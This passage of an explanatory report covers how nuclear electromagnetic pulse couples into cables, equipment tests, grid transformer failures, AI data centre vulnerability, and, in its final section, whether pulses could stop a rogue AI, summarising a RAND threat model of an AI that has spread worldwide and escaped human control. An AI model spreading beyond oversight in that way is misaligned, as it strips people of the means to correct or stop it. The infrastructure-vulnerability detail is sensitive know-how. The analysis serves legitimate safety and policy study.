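| Overhead power line, 1,000 m | 3,000 V | 7,000 V (50 km) |
| Control cable on the ground, 10 m | 130 V | 350 V (75 km) |
| Control cable on the ground, 100 m | 380 V | 780 V (75 km) |
| Vertical cable, 4 m | 1,200 V | 4,000 V (50 km) |

Making the power line ten times longer adds little to the voltage, since a signal picked up far away fades before it reaches the end. The 4 m vertical cable picks up a higher voltage than 100 m of cable on the ground because of the ground reflection described earlier. Half of all lines would exceed these figures, a few by a wide margin. About 1 percent of the ground-level cables could reach 10,000 volts, and a vertical one could reach 70,000.

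### Upset and damage

The pulse can cause an upset, which is a fault that a restart clears, or damage that needs repair or replacement. A processor running at 2.5 billion cycles per second goes through nearly 60 cycles during the main part of an E1 pulse, and its wires may carry false signals throughout. The computer may freeze, or it may continue with corrupted data that nobody notices. An upset can also lead to damage. Savage and colleagues give the example of a boiler whose controller registers water in an empty tank and turns on the heat.

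The small total energy of E1 does not guarantee that electronics are safe, because a little energy can damage a chip if it is concentrated in one of the chip's many tiny parts. Heat spreads only about 2 micrometres through silicon in 10 nanoseconds, so Savage and colleagues consider a cube of silicon about 3.6 micrometres across, which weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ grams. They calculate that if the cube absorbed nearly half of the pulse energy falling on a square metre, its temperature would rise by 690 million degrees. No real circuit would concentrate the energy like that, and they present this only as a crude calculation. But by the same numbers, the cube would reach its melting point with about a ten-millionth of a joule, roughly two millionths of the energy they assumed.

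Much of the energy that destroys a chip may come from its own power supply rather than from the pulse. Digital chips contain pairs of transistors connected in series across the power supply, and normally only one of each pair conducts. If the pulse turns on both, the supply drives a current straight through them and can burn them out. This is one reason equipment is more vulnerable when it is running. A pulse can also damage a machine that is switched off, especially one with long cables attached, but it has to be stronger.

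The effect of a pulse also depends on how long it lasts. A part can pass heat to its surroundings during a long pulse but not during a very short one, so damage from a very short pulse depends on its total energy and requires higher power. This makes equipment less vulnerable to E1, but long cables partly offset the advantage because a pulse can last longer on a cable than it did in the air.

Protection against static electricity also helps. A spark from a person's finger can deliver thousands of volts about as quickly as E1, so manufacturers put small devices at a chip's connections to divert it. Vermeer expects these devices to reduce the effects of E1 but notes that how much they help varies widely and is hard to predict. The devices were designed for an occasional spark at one connection, whereas E1 reaches every cable at once, and a long cable can deliver more energy than a finger.

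Enclosure, cable layout, power state and circuit design all influence how a pulse affects equipment, and they interact. Savage and colleagues report that attempts to predict which part of a system would fail, or to estimate the failure voltage to within a factor of ten, have mostly been wrong, so the only useful evidence comes from exposing real equipment to a pulse.

### Starfish Prime and the Hawaiian street lights

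In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Until then, military planners had not usually considered EMP important in the use of nuclear weapons, according to Crawford (2021), a newsletter on the history of technology. In Hawaii, about 1,400 km away and well towards the edge of the exposed area, some street lights went out and others came on, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens sounded, a microwave telephone link failed, and a transmitter used in an experiment was damaged.

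The street lights are the best-studied case. Fuses blew on about 30 circuits on Oahu, roughly 1 percent of the total, and their lights went out. The lamps were unharmed, and radio, television and ordinary telephone service continued. The circuits normally carried 6.6 amperes, and later analysts estimated that they would fail at about 14. The calculated current from E1 was 140 amperes, ten times that level. If every circuit had received that much current, far more than 1 percent should have failed.

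The angle of the circuits explains at least part of the difference. Sandia National Laboratories, where Vittitoe did his study, published a summary that names two main factors. One was the circuit's angle, which in some cases let the voltage build up as the pulse travelled along the wires. The other was the pulse's rapid rise, which let a large voltage develop before the reflection from the ground cancelled it. Both are consistent with damage to only some of the circuits.

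Starfish is weak evidence that EMP is harmless, though people have used it to argue this. Hawaii received a much weaker field than the worst case, and the island had no transmission lines hundreds of kilometres long. Its equipment used vacuum tubes, electromechanical switches and heavy metal cases. The test is equally weak evidence for the opposite view, because nobody has observed E1 acting on a building full of modern computers. It does establish that E1 can disable working civilian equipment more than a thousand kilometres away, and that neighbouring circuits of the same kind can fare quite differently.

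Starfish also damaged satellites. Radiation caused most of the losses, although popular accounts often attribute them to the pulse. Electrons from the explosion became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and formed an artificial radiation belt, which gradually ruined the solar cells and electronics of satellites that repeatedly passed through it. Crawford mentions damage to several US military satellites. The communications satellite Telstar was launched the day after the test, so the pulse could not have affected it, yet radiation disabled it within months. Such a belt would be a serious problem for any service that depends on satellites in low orbits, but it would not affect computers on the ground, because the atmosphere shields them.

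### The EMP Commission's tests

The EMP Commission, which Congress set up in 2001, paid for tests on then-modern equipment. It exposed control systems inside an EMP simulator, which produces a strong field over a test area, and built a physical model of an office network to measure coupling to cables of different lengths. Other tests included mobile phones and computer servers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*.

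The most detailed public results come from Savage and colleagues, whose company tested equipment chosen from a priority list supplied by the organisation responsible for US grid reliability. While each device was running, they sent a pulse directly into one of its sockets, checked for faults, and then raised the voltage step by step. Most of the pulses rose in 5 nanoseconds and lasted about 50, similar to what E1 would produce on a cable. The programmable logic controllers in the table are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and burners.

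| Equipment | Upset | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Older electromechanical relays | None up to 8,000 V | None up to 8,000 V |
| Electronic relay, serial port | 3,200 V | None with the fast pulse |
| Logic controller, network port | 3,000 V | 4,500 V |
| Logic controller, analogue output | Growing inaccuracy | 1,000 V |
| Eight-port network switch | 2,000–2,500 V | None reported |
| Desktop PC, network port | 4,500–5,000 V | None reported |
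| Desktop PC, serial port | None reported | 750 V |
| Desktop PC, mains plug | No problems | No problems |

Some ports on the same machine were many times tougher than others. The PC's mains plug and telephone modem survived every pulse, while its serial port, a type of connection now rare on PCs, failed at 750 volts. Faults also spread within a device. A pulse into one port of the network switch stopped all eight ports, and a pulse into one controller's serial port apparently destroyed a separate card, perhaps because the current had no proper path to ground.

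A few tests used a much longer pulse of 50 microseconds, which did damage at lower voltages. One controller lost all its analogue outputs at 600 volts, and the well-protected electronic relay lost a port at the same setting. E1 would normally produce a far shorter pulse, even on a cable 1 km long, so these results probably overstate the damage E1 would do.

Earlier tests on telephone exchanges indicated that E1 could put between 1,000 and 10,000 volts on cables inside the building. The network ports failed at 2,000 to 5,000 volts, in the middle of that range, so many networked machines in ordinary buildings would probably crash where the field is strong. Most of these might work again after a restart, and a minority would need new parts.

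These tests could underestimate or overestimate the damage from a real pulse. They could underestimate it because testers pulsed one port at a time, while a real pulse would reach all of them together. Testers also had few samples of each device, all presumably in good condition, and did only a quick check after each pulse, which could miss a corrupted program or a broken safety sensor. The tests could overestimate the damage because an injected pulse always reaches the port, while a real one might not if the cable points the wrong way or runs through a metal duct.

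The tests took place around 2003, so they are weak evidence about the chips in today's AI servers. Current chips have much smaller transistors and run at lower voltages, so a given amount of energy damages them more easily. Other changes may offset this, since many of the links between servers are now optical and the chips sit close together on dense boards with short connections. Tests on twenty-year-old PCs can't show which of these changes matters more.

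Cars also have delicate electronics, but Savage and colleagues expect that probably only a small fraction would fail, because the wiring is short and the metal body gives some protection. They add that this protection could disappear as manufacturers replace metal with lighter materials. The commenter who challenged Macías was closer to the truth on this point. In their view, a wristwatch is much too small to be affected.

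### What later work adds

Idaho National Laboratory, which studied EMP for the US Department of Energy in the mid-2010s, found the existing sources inadequate because they relied on old tests.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US power companies largely fund, then ran its own tests and published the results in 2019. According to Vermeer, they showed that building walls and surge protectors can reduce damage even in strong fields. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force at the US Air Force's Air University soon disputed EPRI's conclusions. In its review (EDTF 2019), it objected that EPRI's method led to much lower failure rates for the grid's more than one million protective relays, and pointed readers to the Commission's 2003 tests. Neither group is disinterested, because EPRI's funders would have to pay for much of any protection and the task force exists to warn about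 electromagnetic threats. In any case, results for relays are only a rough guide to servers, because manufacturers build relays to survive next to high-voltage equipment in substations.

In 2025 Vermeer wrote that the damage even peak fields would do in real conditions was "highly uncertain", and saw no practical way to find out short of an actual high-altitude explosion. That may be too pessimistic for a single server, which could be tested inside a simulator, but it is more convincing for a whole data centre with its cables, pumps and power supply.

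### One server in three places

Shielding can greatly reduce the field that reaches electronics. Engineers measure it in decibels (dB), and the field inside an enclosure is the outside field divided by 10^(dB/20). Vermeer uses a figure of about 20 dB for a building with metal siding and no windows, which reduces the field by a factor of about 10. Masonry or concrete gives less. A hardened room with 80 dB of shielding would reduce the field by a factor of 10,000.

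Suppose a server has 10 cm of exposed internal wire parallel to the field. The table shows the voltage a standard pulse would produce on that wire in two places, one where the field is strongest and one where it equals the average over the exposed area. For the 75 km burst described earlier, that average was about a tenth of the peak.

| Location of the server | Peak field inside | 10 cm wire, strongest point | 10 cm wire, average field |
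|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 50,000 V/m | 5,000 V | 520 V |
| Metal-clad building (20 dB) | 5,000 V/m | 500 V | 52 V |
| Hardened room (80 dB) | 5 V/m | 0.5 V | 0.05 V |

The voltages for a 1 cm wire are a tenth of those shown. The server's metal case would lower them further, by an amount that depends on the openings in the case. Even so, an unprotected server at the strongest point is in serious danger. The same server in a metal-clad building at an average location would probably suffer an upset at worst, and in the hardened room the pulse is barely detectable.

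But this calculation leaves out the cables. An unfiltered power line into the hardened room could bring in thousands of volts, however good the walls are. Every cable that enters therefore needs a filter or a surge protector, and even a water pipe needs a continuous metal joint with the wall around its full circumference.

Holes in a metal shield are more of a problem than thin walls. At 10 million cycles per second, a field penetrates only about 0.03 mm into aluminium, so almost any solid sheet will stop it, but it gets in through gaps around doors, bolted seams and ventilation openings. Engineers can fit ventilation openings with narrow metal tubes, which admit air but block waves below a certain frequency, just as a tunnel blocks a car's AM radio signal. The tubes no longer protect the equipment if someone runs a wire through one.

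### An AI data centre, part by part

An AI data centre has some advantages over an office in keeping out the pulse. It has few windows, racks that are metal cabinets, and often a good deal of metal in its walls. Vermeer suggests that the materials and designs used for large computing sites may shield them especially well. No single figure for shielding applies to all sites, because one may have steel walls and another concrete walls with large openings for air.

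**Accelerators**, the most valuable parts of the site, are probably among the better protected. They sit on dense boards inside metal trays, with mostly short connections, so little of the field reaches them directly. The main danger comes through their power supplies and any copper cables connecting them to other equipment. They also run at nearly full power most of the time, which is when they are most vulnerable.

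Upsets would be disruptive but temporary. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of accelerators, so a fault in a few can stop the whole run. Operators therefore regularly save their progress so that they can restart from the last copy. Permanent damage to some of the chips would also be a limited setback. If one burst disabled a fifth of the world's accelerators, a deliberately high guess, growth at the recent pace would make up the loss in about ten weeks, as long as the factories still worked.

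Glass fibre does not conduct electricity, so a pulse cannot drive a current along it. Using fibre therefore avoids one weakness found in the Commission's tests, where the network ports had copper cables. However, some fibre cables contain metal for strength or protection, and that metal can carry a current into a building. Each fibre also ends in an electronic unit that converts light into electrical signals, and this unit is as exposed as the equipment around it. Long fibre links need powered repeaters, so they can fail for lack of power even when the glass is intact. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that undersea cables have a repeater every 60 to 70 km, powered from stations on the shore.

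The cables that bring in electricity are the largest conductors attached to the site, and an overhead line is likely to pick up thousands of volts. But power equipment is built for high voltages and usually has lightning protection. Transformers, switchgear, batteries and the server's own power supply also sit between the line and a chip, and each may absorb part of the surge or break instead of the chip. The PC's mains plug survived up to 8,000 volts, which is encouraging, although this was one ordinary computer. The electronic controls of the switchgear and batteries are a greater worry, because they connect to sensors through long cables. A fault there could cut off power to thousands of undamaged servers.

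The cooling controls may be the weakest part. Pumps, valves and chillers depend on logic controllers and sensors of the same general kind as those that failed at 600 to 4,500 volts in the Commission's tests. Much of the machinery is outdoors or on the roof, and its cables, some of them vertical, can run for tens of metres with little shielding. If the coolant stops, the racks soon overheat. Modern chips slow down or turn off when they get too hot, so the usual result would be a shutdown. If the pulse had also upset the monitoring system, some hardware might overheat before anyone noticed.

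Controllers are much cheaper than accelerators, and staff can sometimes bypass them and run a pump by hand. But a site may have hundreds of controllers, each with its own program and settings, and after a widespread pulse every factory and waterworks in the region would need the same spares. A data centre could easily stand idle for weeks even if nearly all its accelerators still worked.

Diesel generators were among the equipment that failed in the Soviet Union's high-altitude tests of 1962. Savage and colleagues report this from a 1994 talk by the Russian scientist Vladimir Loborev, and say that E1 was thought to be the cause. The public summary does not include how many generators failed or survived. Modern generators have electronic controllers, which add another way for them to fail.

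Having many generators helps only if they fail independently. If each of the 238 generators planned for the site mentioned earlier had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, about 190 would still start. But generators bought together tend to have the same controller and wiring, so a pulse strong enough to stop one might stop most of them. The staff would find out only when the grid had also failed and they needed the generators.

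## What the pulse does to the power grid

A data centre may need its generators for a few hours or for many months, depending on how badly the pulse damages the power grid. E1 mainly threatens the electronics that control the grid and protect its equipment. Seconds later, E3 drives unwanted currents through long power lines and the large transformers at their ends. The continental United States has three nearly separate grids, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections, so a collapse in one would not necessarily spread to the others.

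### How E3 saturates a transformer

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. Two coils of wire share an iron core, and the current in the first coil magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, 60 times a second in North America. The changing magnetism induces a voltage in the second coil. Iron is heavy and expensive, so manufacturers make the core only somewhat larger than normal operation requires.

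E3 adds a current that hardly changes from one cycle to the next. The large transformers at the two ends of a transmission line usually have a connection to earth, so the line, the transformers and the ground form a complete circuit. The current in it is roughly

*I* = *EL*/*R*

where *E* is the field along the line, *L* is the line's length and *R* is the total resistance of the circuit. This nearly direct current magnetises the core steadily in one direction. During half of each cycle the normal magnetism adds to it, and together they exceed what the iron can carry. The core is then saturated, and the coil draws a large burst of extra current until the cycle reverses.

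Saturation heats the windings and the steel parts around them. It also produces harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the normal frequency and can make protective equipment switch off when it should not. The most immediate danger to the grid comes from reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between generators and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Generators still have to supply it, and when they cannot supply enough, the voltage falls.

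EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017) uses a simple formula for the extra demand:

*Q* = *K* × *V* × *I*

Here *Q* is the reactive power, *V* the voltage and *I* the E3 current, each as a fraction of the transformer's rated value. *K* is 1.8 for transformers above 400,000 volts and 1.5 for the rest. For a 500,000-volt transformer, the formula gives about 1.1 million volt-amperes reactive (Mvar) for each ampere of E3 current per wire. The table applies the formula to a 100 km line with three wires and an illustrative total circuit resistance of 5 ohms.

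| Peak E3 field | Voltage along the line | Total current | Extra demand per transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 V/km (EPRI, 2017) | 2,400 V | 480 A | about 180 Mvar |
| 35 V/km (EPRI, 2019) | 3,500 V | 700 A | about 260 Mvar |
| 85 V/km (EMP Commission) | 8,500 V | 1,700 A | about 620 Mvar |

A large generator can typically supply a few hundred Mvar, so the transformers on a single line could use up the reactive output of one or more generators.

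### From low voltage to a blackout

When the voltage falls, motors in air conditioners and pumps slow down or stall and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. Generators can exceed their normal reactive output only briefly before automatic limiters reduce it. Other devices disconnect generators or lines to protect them, which puts more load on the rest. If this continues, the voltage collapses and the region loses power.

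EPRI simulated the process for a single burst at each of 11 locations, using a model of the US grid at peak summer demand. In five cases the model's equations stopped having a solution, which EPRI treated as a sign of voltage collapse. In two of those, this happened after about 8 seconds, too soon for any operator to act. EPRI estimated that such a collapse would cover several states or more, but less than the whole Eastern or Western interconnection. Two other cases might have produced a collapse in an area the size of a state or smaller. In the remaining four, the grid did not collapse but needed automatic controls to stay stable. The simulation left out harmonics and any damage from E1, so it probably understates the danger.

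A much weaker field has already caused a blackout. In March 1989 a solar storm saturated transformers in Québec and brought down the province's grid. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) puts the storm's field there at about 2 volts per kilometre. According to EPRI, the same storm overheated and damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey.

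Specialists disagree about how often E3 would damage transformers as the storm did at Salem. EPRI's engineers argue that large transformers heat up slowly and that E3 ends within minutes, before most of them reach a dangerous temperature. The task force replies that solar storms also deliver their strongest currents in short bursts, many about as long as E3. It adds that, besides heating a transformer, large currents put mechanical forces on its windings and can break down the insulation between them. Nobody has settled the matter by testing large transformers at full E3 levels.

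### E1 reaches the controls first

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open if they go outside safe limits. Newer relays are small computers connected to long cables, which makes them vulnerable to E1. An EPRI researcher told the EPRI Journal (2017) that the grid cannot operate without the relays in its substations.

The order of the pulses matters because E1 could disable a relay a second or more before E3 begins. The transformer behind that relay would then have no automatic protection while E3 saturated it. Even a working relay might not help, because the breaker it trips could fail. A breaker normally interrupts alternating current when the current passes through zero, which happens 120 times a second. If E3 adds enough direct current, the total never reaches zero, and an electric arc may destroy the breaker.

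Some utility engineers argue that a quick collapse could protect transformers, because once the voltage collapses, breakers will disconnect them before they overheat. A region that loses power within seconds might then, in their view, keep more of its equipment than one whose grid keeps running for minutes. The task force doubts this because it depends on the same breakers and relays.

### Days, months or more than a year

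Blackouts vary widely in length. If the equipment is intact, operators can usually restore power within days. The August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada cut off about 50 million people, most of whom had power again within two days. To restart a dead grid, operators begin with a few power stations that can start without outside electricity. They connect these to other stations and then to customers, a piece at a time, so they need working controls and communications.

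Losing large transformers is far more serious. Most of those in the United States are made abroad, and FERC's *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a summary of a study for the US energy regulator, estimates that replacing them would take more than a year. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and they are too heavy for ordinary roads. A utility can reroute power around one failed transformer, but could hardly do so if dozens failed in the same region.

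The transformers might also survive while E1 ruins thousands of relays, sensors and communication units, a case between these two that public debate often skips. This equipment takes less than a year to manufacture, but technicians would have to find each fault, fit a spare and load the correct settings, often without telephones or reliable fuel for their vehicles. The blackout could plausibly last for weeks or months, depending more on the availability of spare parts and skilled people than on the physics of the pulse.

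### The Soviet test over Kazakhstan

The nearest thing to a test on a working power system took place on 22 October 1962, when the Soviet Union exploded a weapon of about 300 kilotons high above Kazakhstan. Western writers call it Test 184, and Russian scientists did not publicly describe its effects until the 1990s.

Soviet engineers had put instruments on an overhead telephone line about 570 km long. Repeaters divided the line into sections of 40 to 80 km, each with fuses and gas-filled surge protectors. According to the Russian accounts, the surge protectors fired and the fuses blew along the entire line. The pulse also reportedly shut down a power cable about 1,000 km long and started a fire at a power station in Karaganda. The cable was buried under less than a metre of soil, which barely blocks E3.

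The telephone line is better documented than the cable and the fire, because the scientists published technical calculations for it. Evidence for the cable and the fire comes mainly from brief later recollections. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* says only that the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 reportedly damaged communications, power supplies and safety devices. It is also unclear how much equipment in the area survived, or how long repairs took. Still, the test is good evidence that a weapon well below a megaton can disable long lines, including lines with surge protection.

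The EMP Commission based its E3 figure of 85 volts per kilometre for the continental United States on measurements from two of the 1962 Soviet tests. The US Defense Department declassified that work in 2018. The Commission did not claim that 85 was the worst possible value, and gave a figure of 102 for places nearer the magnetic equator.

### Two American assessments

The EMP Commission gave its bleakest public warning in *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017). It expected even the smallest attack to leave parts of the country without electricity, water and food for a year or longer, and probably to kill millions of people, according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. The Commission's chairman, William Graham, said a "widespread protracted blackout" was inevitable after such an attack, and Radasky and Pry repeat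 his words in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Attack*. Utility Dive reports that the Commission warned in testimony that year that a North Korean attack could kill up to 90 percent of Americans within a year.

In its 2019 study, conducted over three years with 63 US utilities, EPRI expected a regional blackout at worst, with little damage to large transformers. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, project leader Randy Horton says the findings "do not support the belief that HEMPs can cause nationwide blackouts lasting for years". The table compares the main assumptions and conclusions.

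| | EMP Commission and its allies | EPRI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak E1 field | 50,000 V/m | 25,000 V/m, and 50,000 V/m as a severe case |
| Peak E3 field | 85 V/km | 35 V/km |
| Number of explosions | One or several | One |
| Voltage at which relays began to fail in tests | 3,000–5,000 V | 15,000 V |
| Parts of the grid covered | Power stations, transmission and local distribution | Transmission only |
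| Relays damaged or upset | Possibly far more than EPRI's estimate | 5 percent, or 15 percent in the severe case |
| Large transformers | Widespread damage possible | Widespread damage unlikely |
| Blackout | A year or longer | Several states, with normal recovery if E1 protection is in place |
| Deaths | Millions, or up to 90 percent of Americans | No estimate |

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, which sides with the Commission, accuses EPRI of choosing mild assumptions throughout. EPRI assumed explosions that would not produce the strongest fields, and it took its E3 field from a Los Alamos calculation that other specialists had not reviewed. To test whether E1 alone could bring down the grid, EPRI simulated the sudden loss of 215 line connections, a random 1 percent of those where relays might be affected. The grid remained stable, but EPRI acknowledged that one simulation with one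 random choice is weak evidence.

The task force also compares EPRI's forecast with the 2003 blackout, which began when overgrown trees touched power lines and cut off more than 70,000 MW of demand. EPRI predicted that a HEMP would cut off 27,870 MW in the same interconnection, about 40 percent as much. The comparison shows that small faults can spread a long way, but not that a larger disturbance must cause a larger collapse, because lines touch trees every year without causing a blackout of that size.

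Horton, on EPRI's side, objects that the military protection some people wanted utilities to adopt was never designed for substations and is very expensive. His slides, *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019), present the 2019 study as a way to reconcile earlier studies that disagreed about E3. EPRI also measured how relays failed, whereas many of the more pessimistic forecasts rely on older equipment tests or on judgement. The task force concedes that some of EPRI's test results agree with recent work for the Defense Department.

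The two sides disagree less about the physics than their conclusions suggest. Horton reports that relays failed at lower injected voltages than EPRI had expected, and that cables would pick up more voltage than expected. He also says that normal recovery depends on protection against E1. At the time, EPRI had only begun testing such protection at a dozen or so substations, so its reassuring forecast did not apply to the grid as it was then. EPRI also left out power stations, local distribution and the gas supply, any of which could delay recovery.

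The Commission's case has a different weakness, which is that a stronger field would make a regional collapse more likely without necessarily burning out hundreds of transformers or making repairs take a year. Deaths on the scale the Commission describes would also require food and water supplies to fail for months with little outside help. The mortality figure is therefore no more reliable than the estimate of how long the power would stay off. A single burst seems most likely to cause a regional blackout, with repairs to controls taking weeks or months in the worst-hit areas. A year-long national blackout remains possible, especially after several bursts, but neither the tests nor the simulations establish that it would happen.

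### Rabinowitz's dissent

Three decades before the 2019 study, Rabinowitz, a physicist at EPRI, went much further. His paper *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid* concluded that the fast pulse from a single explosion was no more harmful to the grid than lightning and was very unlikely to black out the country.

Rabinowitz's best argument concerns the power lines themselves. Lightning once raised a 110,000-volt line in Arkansas to 5 million volts within 2 microseconds, without serious consequences. E1 also raises the voltage on all three wires of a line almost equally, so there is little voltage between them to cause an arc. In more recent work, Das and colleagues agree that E1 rarely damages the wires, but write that it endangers the equipment the wires connect. Rabinowitz is less convincing about this equipment. He expected compact control equipment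 to pick up little of the pulse, and large transformers to weaken whatever came down the power lines, but E1 can also enter through control cables. Unlike lightning, which strikes one place at a time, E1 reaches thousands of substations at once.

Rabinowitz also calculated that if the standard pulse of his day covered an area the size of the United States at full strength, it would contain about six times the energy of the gamma rays heading towards the Earth. This is a sound objection to press reports of a uniform field from coast to coast, but careful models don't assume one. He estimated an average peak of 3,000 volts per metre, which is not far below the 5,200 that Savage and colleagues' calculation implies for a different burst.

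He also argued that nobody in countries near the Soviet tests had complained of power failures. This is weak evidence, since later Russian accounts describe damage inside the Soviet Union itself that had gone unreported for decades. The largest gap in his paper is that it barely discusses E3 and does not consider saturation, which caused the collapses in EPRI's later simulations.

### What the national laboratories have modelled

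Researchers at Los Alamos and Sandia are building a model that combines E1, E3 and the response of the grid. Their published work so far covers separate parts of the problem.

May, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids*, ran 762 simulated events on an artificial grid with 7,173 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The grid resembles that of Texas without revealing details of the real one. Each event was centred on one of the state's 254 counties, with three runs per county. The chance that a line failed was

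*P* = *k*(1 − *r*/*R*)

where *r* is the line's distance from the centre, *R* is the radius of the affected area (100 km) and *k* is the chance of failure at the centre. The researchers removed the failed lines five at a time until the equations for the flow of power had no solution. On average the grid reached that point after losing about 650 lines, or roughly 10 percent of the total. The number hardly depended on whether the event was centred on a city or on empty country.

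This is an estimate of how many lost lines such a grid can withstand, not how many a real pulse would disconnect. The failure formula is a placeholder that makes damage fall off evenly in every direction, unlike the real E1 pattern, and leaves out E3. EPRI's estimate that E1 would affect 5 to 15 percent of relays is concerning because it is close to the 10 percent threshold. But a damaged relay does not always disconnect its line, and losses spread over half a continent may affect a grid differently from losses close together.

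Das and colleagues worked on estimating the chance that a given component fails at a given voltage. Tests are expensive, so laboratories often have results for only one or two samples of a device. In one of the better-sampled tests, testers pulsed 12 identical trip coils, the parts that release a circuit breaker, at rising voltages until their insulation failed, but got usable data for only nine. Earlier pulses may also have weakened the coils before the final pulse broke them, and Das and colleagues' method allows for this.

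The method is Bayesian: it starts from an expert's estimate and adjusts it to fit the test results. As a simplified example, suppose an expert thinks a device has a 20 percent chance of failing at some voltage, and that opinion is given the weight of ten tests. If one real test then ends in failure, the estimate rises to 3 in 11, or 27 percent, whereas the test alone would give 100 percent. If the expert had started at 80 percent, the estimate would rise to 9 in 11, or 82 percent. With so little data, the result depends mostly on the starting opinion, as the researchers acknowledge. Such models make the uncertainty explicit, but researchers cannot use them to decide between EPRI and the Commission until laboratories test many more components.

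### How long a data centre could run without the grid

When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. Many operators keep enough fuel on site for a day or two. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so an AI data centre that draws 1,000 MW would burn about 6 million litres a day. At 30,000 litres per tanker, that is 200 deliveries a day, or about one every seven minutes.

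A government would probably not allow this in a region without power, because hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges would need the same fuel, and the refineries and pumps that supply it also depend on electricity. A site could instead stop its accelerators and power only its storage, network equipment, security and basic cooling. If that took 5 percent of the normal power, two days of fuel would last about 40 days. Diesel can therefore preserve an AI data centre through a fairly long blackout, but can keep it computing for only a few days.

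A gas plant on the site would protect the computers' power supply better than any number of diesel generators could, because it runs continuously and its line to the computers is short. Even at the Commission's 85 volts per kilometre, a 2 km line would pick up only 170 volts from E3, compared with 8,500 volts for a 100 km line. If the site is also connected to the grid, E3 currents from distant lines can reach its transformers. Disconnecting in time would make the site safer, but an attack would probably come without warning.

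E1 still endangers a private plant's electronic controls. Rabinowitz cites a 1983 Sandia study that found no substantial threat to nuclear power plants and applies the result to other kinds of plant, but plants then had far fewer digital controls. EPRI's 2019 study did not cover generation, which Horton told Utility Dive is "a different animal" from transmission.

The gas supply may be the weaker point. A gas plant usually stores little or no fuel, and the pipeline that feeds it needs compressors and control systems, some of which run on grid electricity. During a severe freeze in Texas in February 2021, power cuts shut down gas facilities, which left power stations short of fuel and made the blackout worse. A plant near a gas field, with compressors that burn gas from the pipeline, would be more likely to keep running than one at the end of a long supply route.

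The table assumes that E1 has not disabled the data centre itself.

| State of the regional grid | Site with diesel backup only | Site with its own gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Dark for days, equipment intact | Computes until the fuel runs low, then waits | Can continue |
| Controls damaged, weeks to months | Mostly idle, with essential systems on | Can continue if its controls work and gas arrives |
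| Large transformers lost, a year or more | Idle or abandoned | Could run for long periods, with staff, spare parts and gas |

A large site also has big transformers. If those fail, it may wait a year for replacements, even after the surrounding region has power again. A private plant that survived would be one of the few sources of electricity within hundreds of kilometres, so a government might well connect it to hospitals and waterworks before letting anyone use it to train an AI model.

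## Whether a pulse could be used to stop a rogue AI

A government that wanted to stop an AI with electromagnetic pulses could choose the height and position of every burst for that purpose. In an ordinary nuclear war, most pulses would be a by-product of attacks with other aims. Pulses would therefore have the best chance of ending AI if they were used deliberately. If a government could not rely on planned bursts to stop an AI, the incidental pulses of a war are unlikely to be more reliable.

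On an internet forum about AI risk, people use "burn all GPUs" as shorthand for a single drastic act that would stop everyone from building dangerous AI. One participant asked whether a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could literally destroy all GPUs. Someone replied that electronics without long wires would almost certainly survive, but that grid transformers, pipelines and the repeaters in fibre-optic cables might not. The GPUs might still work, but their owners could lack the electricity to run them or the connection to reach them.

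This fits the evidence on coupling fairly well, although "almost certainly" is too strong for a server in the open where the field is strongest. Another participant instead objected that people who burned all GPUs without an advanced AI on their side would unite the world against them and gain only a one-time delay.

### Vermeer's four assumptions

Vermeer's RAND paper (November 2025) treats the idea much more carefully. He said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options" without considering how well they would work. In the paper, he considers only an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without people to maintain it, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He also considers only measures the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. Few measures meet all these conditions,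 but HEMP might.

Vermeer argues that it would be a viable option only if four assumptions all held:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics on which the AI depends.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons, and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would harm the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it harmed people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive attack of their own.

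### Enough damage to electronics

Vermeer considers the first assumption highly uncertain, mainly because buildings weaken the pulse and large computing sites may do so especially well. He counts a place as strongly exposed if it receives more than 75 percent of the peak field. By his figures, a 10 cm wire inside a metal-clad building would pick up about 375 volts at that level, less than the 500 volts that he says could permanently damage small components. Many chips in such a building could therefore survive even in the strongly exposed area, unless the pulse reached them through a cable.

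Vermeer relies partly on EPRI's 2019 study for the claim that shielding and surge protection help. Participants in the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force criticized that study in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). They praised EPRI for testing digital relays, but warned that a grid protected as EPRI recommended would still have vulnerable transformers, generating equipment, communications and data systems. If they are right, a deliberate pulse would do more damage than EPRI's study suggests, both to the systems an AI depends on and to those people depend on. That would make the first assumption more plausible and the third less plausible.

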